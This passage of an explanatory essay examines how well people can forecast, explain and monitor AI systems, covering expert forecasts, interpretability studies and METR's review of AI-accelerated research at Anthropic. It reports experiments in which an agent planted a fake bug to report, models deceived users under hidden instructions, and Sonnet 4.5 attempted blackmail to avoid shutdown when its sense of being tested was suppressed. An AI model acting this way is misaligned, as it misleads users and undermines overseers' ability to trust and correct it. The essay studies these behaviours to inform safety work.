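Larger, instruction-trained models were more predictable in one respect. Their results varied less when the researchers phrased the same question in 15 different ways. Zhou and colleagues doubt that the other problems are inevitable. Developers had aimed for high benchmark scores and often penalised hedging, so the models learned to attempt everything. The researchers suggest training models on data about what people find difficult and which errors they overlook.

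### Newer models and longer tasks

Both studies are now dated. They left out models that reason at length before answering and models that use other programs. A model that passes a sum to a calculator should rarely get it wrong, even if its own method of adding is strange.

Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same faults in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. These examples, which they call anecdotal, show that the faults persisted in those models but not how often they occurred. In tests of 2025 models, Hägele's team found that errors became more random as models reasoned for longer. This would make the remaining errors harder for a user to anticipate, though the experiment didn't measure what users expected.

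Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the coauthors predicted how well an AI agent would do on a long task. They knew how the agent worked but not which research questions it would get. Seven gave it at most a 30% chance of writing a paper that would satisfy the researchers who had originally worked on the question, while one gave it a 95% chance. When asked what would hold the agent back, seven chose creativity and judgement, and one chose execution.

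The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results on both questions, so most of the twelve had foreseen roughly where the difficulty would lie. Two attempts are too few to tell whether 20% or 50% was the better forecast, and the twelve were specialists who knew the system's design. Still, their forecasts show that people can foresee some aspects of a capable agent's work.

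### How experts did on the pace of progress

Forecasting tournaments offer a longer record, though mostly on how fast AI will improve. One in 2022 brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters" to discuss threats to humanity. As *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains, most superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what had happened by 2025. On AI, both groups had expected too little:

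| What happened | Probability from experts in the field | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

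A forecast that gave an event a low probability isn't necessarily wrong if the event happens. Four surprises in the same direction are more suspicious, but they aren't independent, because faster progress in language models contributed to all of them.

The same people overestimated climate technology. The median superforecaster thought that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert said 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million, so forecasters don't underestimate every technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the program.

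The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025, it asked them how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

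The set had only 15 problems, so the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two correct solutions, but GPT-5.2 found five. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to those already solved. The experts were too cautious, but the improvement was smaller than a jump from one problem to five suggests.

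The panel was also cautious about time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the longest software tasks, measured in human working time, that an agent can complete at a given success rate. When a new survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the rise that the experts had expected over eight months appeared in less than three weeks.

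Another group did better on benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews the forecasts the organisation had gathered for 2025. The median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how prominent an issue AI would become for the public.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes its forecasters as mostly people with a few years' experience in AI who expected very rapid progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their success over one year doesn't show that their 2030 forecast is right. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to what people believed about long-term risks.

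### A wrong date and a wrong description

Most of these forecasters misjudged when a machine would be able to do something, not how a given machine would behave. A superforecaster who gave a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 was badly wrong about the date, but could still have said that a gold-medal system would write correct proofs. With emergent misalignment, researchers already had GPT-4o and knew roughly what it could do, but didn't foresee that training it on insecure code would make it hostile.

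Errors about dates are also easier to correct than failures to anticipate a behaviour, which leave no forecast to adjust. If experts repeatedly underestimate progress on benchmarks, a reader can shift their next forecast upwards or extend the trend instead. Tournaments can include questions only about behaviours that someone has thought of, so they will tend to miss the surprises that matter most for the argument about unpredictability.

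Misjudging the pace of AI progress can still make AI behaviour harder to predict. If a government expects agents to handle day-long tasks in 2030 and they do so in 2027, it has three fewer years to test such agents and learn how they behave.

### What AI researchers believe

Surveys of AI researchers have included more direct questions about explanation and self-improvement. The research group AI Impacts runs the largest series. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those contacted. All had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Each answered only some of the questions, so the result for each question comes from a smaller group.

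One survey question was whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. This meant that the AI could correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision was a good one. Only about a fifth of the researchers asked thought this was more likely than not. The question did not cover prediction, which can succeed without an explanation.

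Another question described the argument for an intelligence explosion, that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Slightly more than half of those asked gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in August 2025, a different group of experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance of a milder acceleration, in which "effective compute" (computing power combined with improvements in algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The two results are compatible because researchers can find an argument plausible without expecting its conditions to hold by 2029.

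AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

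The researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier the answer was 2047, and in 2022 it was 2059. But when asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the researchers answered 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and it also puzzled the people who ran the survey. A gap this large makes it risky to treat either year as a forecast that the researchers would defend.

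Assuming it happens before 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms excellent professionals at most non-physical work, which looks like an easier milestone. The experts were asked when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, so they were predicting each other's opinions as well as the technology.

Answers also depend on who is asked. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences it draws its sample from. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the staff of one such company, Anthropic. 91% of staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff think that by then AI could handle four-fifths or more of what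 they now do at work, compared with 5% of US workers. Staff see the newest systems up close, but people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to take a job at an AI company. The survey can't separate these two explanations for the gap.

Researchers don't even agree on whether recursive self-improvement already exists. The publication Cybernews asked 103 of them in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26% said it does, while 35% thought it was between 3 and 25 years away. The respondents had access to much the same published evidence, so they probably disagreed about how much human involvement the term allows as well as about what AI systems can do.

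## How far humans can explain a system after it is built

People who could not foresee a design may still be able to predict what it will do if they can take it apart once it exists. Researchers largely managed this with the modular addition network and the learned optimizers, but those networks were small and each did one job. A large language model does thousands of jobs, so researchers usually have to explain it one answer at a time. Even a convincing explanation of one answer does little to help people predict others unless some of it also applies to them.

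### Tracing a single answer

A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, so people learn little by watching it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got around this when they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Their method works as follows:

1. They train a second network to imitate many of the model's calculations. It has 30 million units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to something people can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.
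2. For a particular prompt, they add a correction wherever the imitation differs from the original. Nobody can interpret the corrections, but their size indicates how much the explanation leaves out.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer. They draw the effects as arrows, remove the weak ones, and group features with similar meanings by hand. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph.
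4. They return to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph implies.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. A weaker path ran directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

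The graph for 36 + 59 was less like the methods taught in school. One set of features estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. Another set used only the last digits, and had in effect memorised that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together these give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph showed no such procedure. Nothing in training required the model's explanation to match its method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them as training adjusted its weights.

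### Whether a trace predicts anything new

The replacement tests are predictions of a kind, since the researchers labelled the features before measuring what happened. One test went well beyond the original sum. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the first volume. Replacing the feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the model's answer to 1998, as the explanation implied. However, the researchers had not predicted that the feature would be active in citations. They found this by looking through texts in which it was active.

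It is also more useful to know what a model will do when left alone than what it will do when someone tampers with it. A smaller network provides a better example of predicting a model's ordinary behaviour. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes earlier work by Quirke and Barez, who analysed a network that added five-digit numbers and showed that it failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carried 1 has to pass through four further digits. Only about one random sum in 22,000 requires this. A test of 1,000 random sums would therefore include no such case about 96% of the time, but anyone who understood the network's weakness could find the failure at once.

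Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these explain only a small part of what the model did. Still, the graphs corrected the researchers' expectation that Claude wrote rhyming verse by improvising until the end of the line. In about half the poems they examined, features for possible rhyming words were active before the line began.

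For safety, people would like to know that a model has no hidden aim or harmful habit, but a method that often finds nothing intelligible can't establish that. Lindsey and colleagues write that looking for a problem and finding none would be only slight evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, its post about the research, that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

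### Words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's next method takes fewer resources and covers less of the model's calculation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues, introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, now or later. The researchers measure how a small change in each internal number affects the later score of every word, and average the effects over 1,000 texts. Suppose raising one number by 1 raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another. The average effect is 2, so if the number is 1.5 in a new text, it adds 3 to the lens's score for "spider".

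The list can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider". The researchers then replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In similar replacements on 50 questions, the expected new answer became the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

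Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to a global workspace. According to a theory in neuroscience, the brain's specialised processes share such a workspace, a small store whose contents are available for speech and deliberate thought. Much of what a model does seems to bypass its workspace. In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's workspace while it read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in that language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

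If the theory is right that a model reasons silently with things it could say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it acts when uninterrupted. To test this, the researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks and asked it to reflect, for instance on the most honest thing it could do. They trained it only on the reflections, which drew on ethical principles, and then tested it without asking it to reflect.

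One test used 27 records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and planted one to report. After training, the model's average dishonesty score, where 1 meant presenting the fake bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to mislead the user, its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Suppressing the trained model's patterns for words such as "honest" and "ethical" raised these scores to 0.22 and 0.23, respectively.

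This is a success for the theory, because people used it to predict the direction, though not the size, of a change in behaviour that they had not trained directly. The result on dishonesty supports their explanation more strongly than the result on deception, where suppressing the patterns reversed only part of the improvement and also made the untrained model worse. Some of the improvement on deception may have come from changes that the lens doesn't detect.

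The lens can also help people judge whether a test is a good guide to a model's behaviour elsewhere. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers suppressed the patterns for words connected with tests and fiction, it did so in 13 of 180. A forecast based only on the original runs would have been too optimistic for a similar situation that the model didn't recognise as a test. Suppressing the patterns might have had other effects, though, so 13 in 180 is not an estimate of how often this would happen in practice.

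Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which calculations will use the workspace. A harmful habit that a model had practised enough might bypass it, as fluent Spanish does. The lens works best for ideas with one-word names, and no one can make sense of some of its lists. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Dehaene and Naccache's outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), is not a fully independent check, because their questions to the researchers partly shaped the final report.

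### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

All these explanations use ideas that people already have, such as spiders and last digits. A more capable system might use others. AlphaZero is a useful case because it plays chess better than any person and learned without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that it still developed many concepts human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack.

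Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it had rejected, and searched for a pattern of internal activity that was stronger throughout the preferred one. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the lists of numbers that describe the network's activity in the preferred and rejected lines, the pattern *v* has to satisfy

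*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step they compared. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If *z*⁺ is (3, 1) and *z*⁻ is (1, 1), for example, the pattern (1, 0) gives 3 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected one. Among the patterns that fit, the method favours those with few entries other than zero, since a concept should leave out whatever is irrelevant.

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI program improve, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then collected chess positions in which the best plan used the concept. In one position, most players would use a rook to press the attack on Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan was slow and relieved the pressure on the king, but it was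 the only one that kept White's advantage.

The pupils were four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. They tried to solve positions on their own, studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and then tried again. They were better at finding AlphaZero's moves after the lessons. Schut and colleagues say only that the results "suggest" an improvement, which is appropriate because with four players, one person's good day can noticeably change the average.

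These players could evidently learn to predict more of AlphaZero's moves, although under Vinge's principle they should have been unable to predict its exact moves. They learned from examples, and Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them. People can therefore get better at predicting a system without being able to state what they have learned.

This is also some evidence that people can grasp at least some of the ideas a superhuman system uses. It doesn't show how many are beyond them, because the researchers had discarded every concept that failed their test of teachability. The pupils were also exceptional, and chess has fixed rules and a clear result. It would be harder to teach people a machine's concepts in a field where nobody could check whether the machine's plan was good.

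### Asking a model to explain itself

It would be much easier to ask a language model for its reasons. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong, but an inaccurate account can still help someone predict a model's answers. Someone who believed that Claude carried the 1 would correctly expect it to answer 95. They would be less able to predict its mistakes, because Claude's actual method involved estimating, which can go wrong on different sums than carrying does.

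Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much such explanations help. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Another model, the predictor, then had to guess the first model's answer to a similar question in which up to two details were different. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

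(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it provides 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the model. That was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

A model's own explanations were also more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks. This finding is compatible with the mistaken account of how 36 and 59 were added, because a model might correctly report which facts affected its answer without being able to report the steps it took.

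Sometimes the explanation made predictions worse. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models were generally hiding social bias. In questions about income, misleading explanations were more common when the person's education or occupation changed than when their race or sex did, so the models may simply have been bad at describing how they used the most relevant facts.

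Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more useful self-explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among commercial models. In this test, greater capability did not make self-explanations less informative, but above a modest level it did not reliably improve them either.

A later study, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), tested explanations of mistakes and unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations, with less encouraging results. Ordinary explanations did not help any of the five predictors, which ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models to explain themselves better produced explanations that helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false. Mayne's questions had a fixed list of facts and two possible answers, but people most need help with strange behaviour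 in open-ended settings, where the explanations seem to have been useless.

Most of these studies use models as predictors because experiments with people are slow and expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict without relying on the explanation, so their success may not show that the explanation was informative, and tests with people are a necessary check. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which both people and models make predictions in two phases to test whether an explanation improves their predictions.

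### Proofs that a computer can check

People can sometimes rely on a result without an explanation of how it was produced. If a program reports that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97, anyone can check this by multiplying, without knowing how the program found the factors.

Machine-checked proof extends this to more complicated claims. The claim and every step of the argument are written in a formal language, such as Lean, and a checking program confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. For instance, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can start by writing the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*. A rule of algebra turns 2*a* + 2*b* into 2(*a* + *b*), which is even by definition. The checker applies the same rules whether the proof came from a mathematician, a neural network or a program that writes symbols at random, so people need to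 trust the checker and the axioms but not the source of the proof.

A proof can also support a very strong prediction about a program. If an AI system writes a program for sorting lists and proves that its output is always in increasing order, people can be sure that no input will produce a list in the wrong order. But a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would satisfy the same claim. The claim should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. People can therefore skip the proof, but they still have to understand exactly what it proves, which is manageable for sorting but very difficult for a property such as "harmless".

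People learn nothing about a system's next action from a valid proof it has written. A system that has written a thousand correct proofs might still behave badly when someone gives it an email account. Proofs allow people to use the work of a system they don't understand, provided they can state precisely what they want and the system affects the world only through work that they check.

### "Grown more than designed"

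OpenAI's chief scientist compares the study of AI systems to neuroscience in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on September 6 (Pachocki, 2026). The essay describes these systems as "grown more than designed". Researchers can discover small mechanisms inside them but can't fully describe how the whole works.

Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and says their results sometimes surprise the company, although OpenAI can predict some of them in advance, as it did with GPT-4's loss. He says the results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable, and that it is increasingly difficult to tell exactly how capable a system is as it surpasses people in more respects. He worries most about how a model will apply what it has learned to situations unlike its training. He says there is no satisfactory theory of this and doubts that people will develop one soon without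 help from more powerful AI.

OpenAI has instead relied heavily on reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. Pachocki reports that the company's evaluations show this reasoning becoming less dependable as a guide. The essay gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how fast it is declining. His report still carries some weight, because he has seen evidence outsiders haven't and is describing a weakness in his own company's main method. He thinks researchers may be able to improve the method, perhaps by combining it with others that examine a model's internal activity.

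The published experiments don't show that a more capable model is always harder to explain. Replacing one idea with another worked more often in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens also takes little enough effort that engineers can recalculate it for each new model, whereas an attribution graph requires training an imitation of the model with millions of features and then a lot of human study. If a system often produced new versions of itself, that difference in effort could determine whether anyone examined them all.

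Even so, researchers' ability to explain AI systems is probably improving more slowly than the systems' capabilities. Researchers have mostly explained single answers, short puzzles or behaviour they already suspected, while newer systems work for hours with tools and other agents. There is also no agreed measure of how much of a model people understand. Lindsey and colleagues' figure of a quarter applies to the prompts they happened to try on one model, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often the lens gives an intelligible result.

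How far explanation falls behind depends partly on what developers do. Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. That will happen only if companies delay new systems until they understand existing ones better, and he argues that outside auditors, governments or international bodies should enforce such limits.

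## Laboratory records of AI doing AI research

Experiments on automated research usually give a program one well-defined problem. AI companies also use their models every day to help build the next ones, and records of this work are the most direct evidence of how close AI development has come to self-improvement that people can't follow. The most detailed public records are about Anthropic.

### Twice the earlier pace

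Anthropic let METR, which measures AI agents' time horizons, study its internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

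The most precise published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For example, if it used to rise by 10 points a year, it would now rise by 19, and a forecast that extended the old trend for a year would be 9 points too low.

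A confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for faults in the index. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

Epoch AI has found a pattern that could produce this effect. Progress on three of its four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first one in February 2025, so more than half of METR's comparison period came before it. If progress ran at a speed of 1 for the first 11 months of that period and 2 for the remaining 8, the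 average would be about 1.4. Progress that then continued at 2 would seem to have sped up by a factor of 1.4. But Epoch AI also found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance. A jump in the middle of the comparison period would raise the average and make later progress look slower by comparison.

METR considered other causes and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though it called this number very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the 80% is a share of the added speed, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. Under METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, AI might have added anywhere from about a quarter of the old pace to more than one and a half times that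 pace.

A doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. In Burtsev's model, for instance, improvements feed on themselves only if each one leads to a larger one, and a single doubling can occur whether or not that happens. METR saw no evidence of obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the study.

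### What the models contribute

Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants. Research there advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous AI contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

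The stricter definitions of recursive self-improvement require a system to design and build its successors with little human direction, which Claude doesn't do. If anything at Anthropic improves itself, it is the whole company, where people choose the goals and use one model to build the next. A chip maker that designs new chips on computers containing its old ones is arguably similar. But people's share of the work can shrink gradually, and there may be no clear moment when the models take over. OpenAI aims to have a system by March 2028 that could carry research forward itself, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress".

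Anthropic's staff describe a much larger effect than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported about half that a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

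The arithmetic behind METR's second reason is known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half the work 12 times as fast but doesn't affect the rest. The first half now takes about 4 days and the second still takes 50, so the whole project goes about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. A twelvefold gain for individuals could therefore no more than double the company's pace. In this example, the work AI doesn't speed up now takes more than 90% of the time, so anyone who wants to go faster has to shorten it. If that work includes checking what the AI did, there will be pressure to spend less time checking.

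An earlier and more careful poll gave a lower figure. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was four times as much, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate such gains.

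Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold productivity gain, taken literally, would mean Anthropic's managers would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if their technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay describes a gain this large as very unlikely. Anthropic's employees may instead have been thinking mainly of the tasks that AI does well.

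### Eight times as much code

Records of people's work avoid some of the problems with polls. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, after four years in which the amount had stayed level. Anthropic concedes that counting lines measures quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

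Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much a researcher's total output grows when they produce eight times as much code. He argues that if each line is as useful as before, output more than doubles in every standard economic model he considered. He says that this is his own opinion, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude, but no second person, checked the mathematics.

One common model sets output equal to the square root of code multiplied by everything else a researcher does, such as reading and planning. If code increases eightfold and the rest stays the same, output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But if half the new total adds nothing useful, useful code increases fourfold and output doubles. If three-quarters adds nothing, output increases by a factor of about 1.4. The 2.8 figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption, which nobody has checked, that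 a line of code is as useful as it was before.

In a stricter model, each finished piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. A researcher who used to spend half her time on each could at most double her output of both, even if coding took no time, because the other work would then fill her day. In that model, an eightfold increase is possible only if the other work has also become faster or if much of the code doesn't go into finished research. A commenter on Kwa's note described the second possibility, saying that AI had made it easier to test product ideas, so people tested more of them but found good ones about as often as before.

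Anthropic's examples suggest that some of the extra code is useful but less important than the code people wrote before. Its staff now use Claude for exploratory tools and for repairs they had long put off. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Without Claude, nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes didn't speed up the next model by four years.

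### Choosing what to try next

People at Anthropic still choose most of the goals, and the company considers research judgement their main remaining advantage. It tested this with records of real work from January to March 2026, in which researchers and Claude had investigated open-ended problems such as why a training run kept crashing. The test went as follows:

1. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a direction that turned out to be a detour.
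2. It gave various Claude models the record up to that moment and asked each what it would do next.
3. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of the 129 moments. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so in 64%, or about 17 more moments.

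Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researchers had chosen badly, so a score of 51% doesn't mean that the model was as good as they were. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose a researcher makes 100 decisions, of which 10 are weak. If these rates held, replacing all her choices with the model's would improve about 6 of the weak ones and 18 of the strong ones. The other 76 would be no better, and many would probably be worse. The model's advice is therefore most valuable to someone who can judge when to take it.

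The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same moments. It suggests that judgement is improving, but the models being compared and the judge were all versions of Claude, and might share preferences that a human expert would not.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also found that the agents' judgement lagged behind their execution. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' results. Anthropic's test covered only a single next step, while a paper depends on hundreds of them, and an early mistake can waste all the work that follows.

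Anthropic argues that its models could greatly speed up research even if they never acquired good judgement. Most progress in AI is incremental, it says, and consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people did only the small part of the work that sets a direction, each could direct far more research than before. This seems plausible, but each person would also have less time to understand any one project.

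### What outsiders could have known

People outside Anthropic had little chance of measuring the acceleration. In May 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. The newsletter thezvi later pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models. Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and including the unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

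Anthropic's public statements also made the acceleration seem smaller. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August 2026 risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version that METR read. That version gave a central estimate of just under two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

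METR's range easily covers both "just under two" and "about two", but even this small difference may matter for decisions because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for the automation of research. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had by July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the assessment and the policy as implying that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

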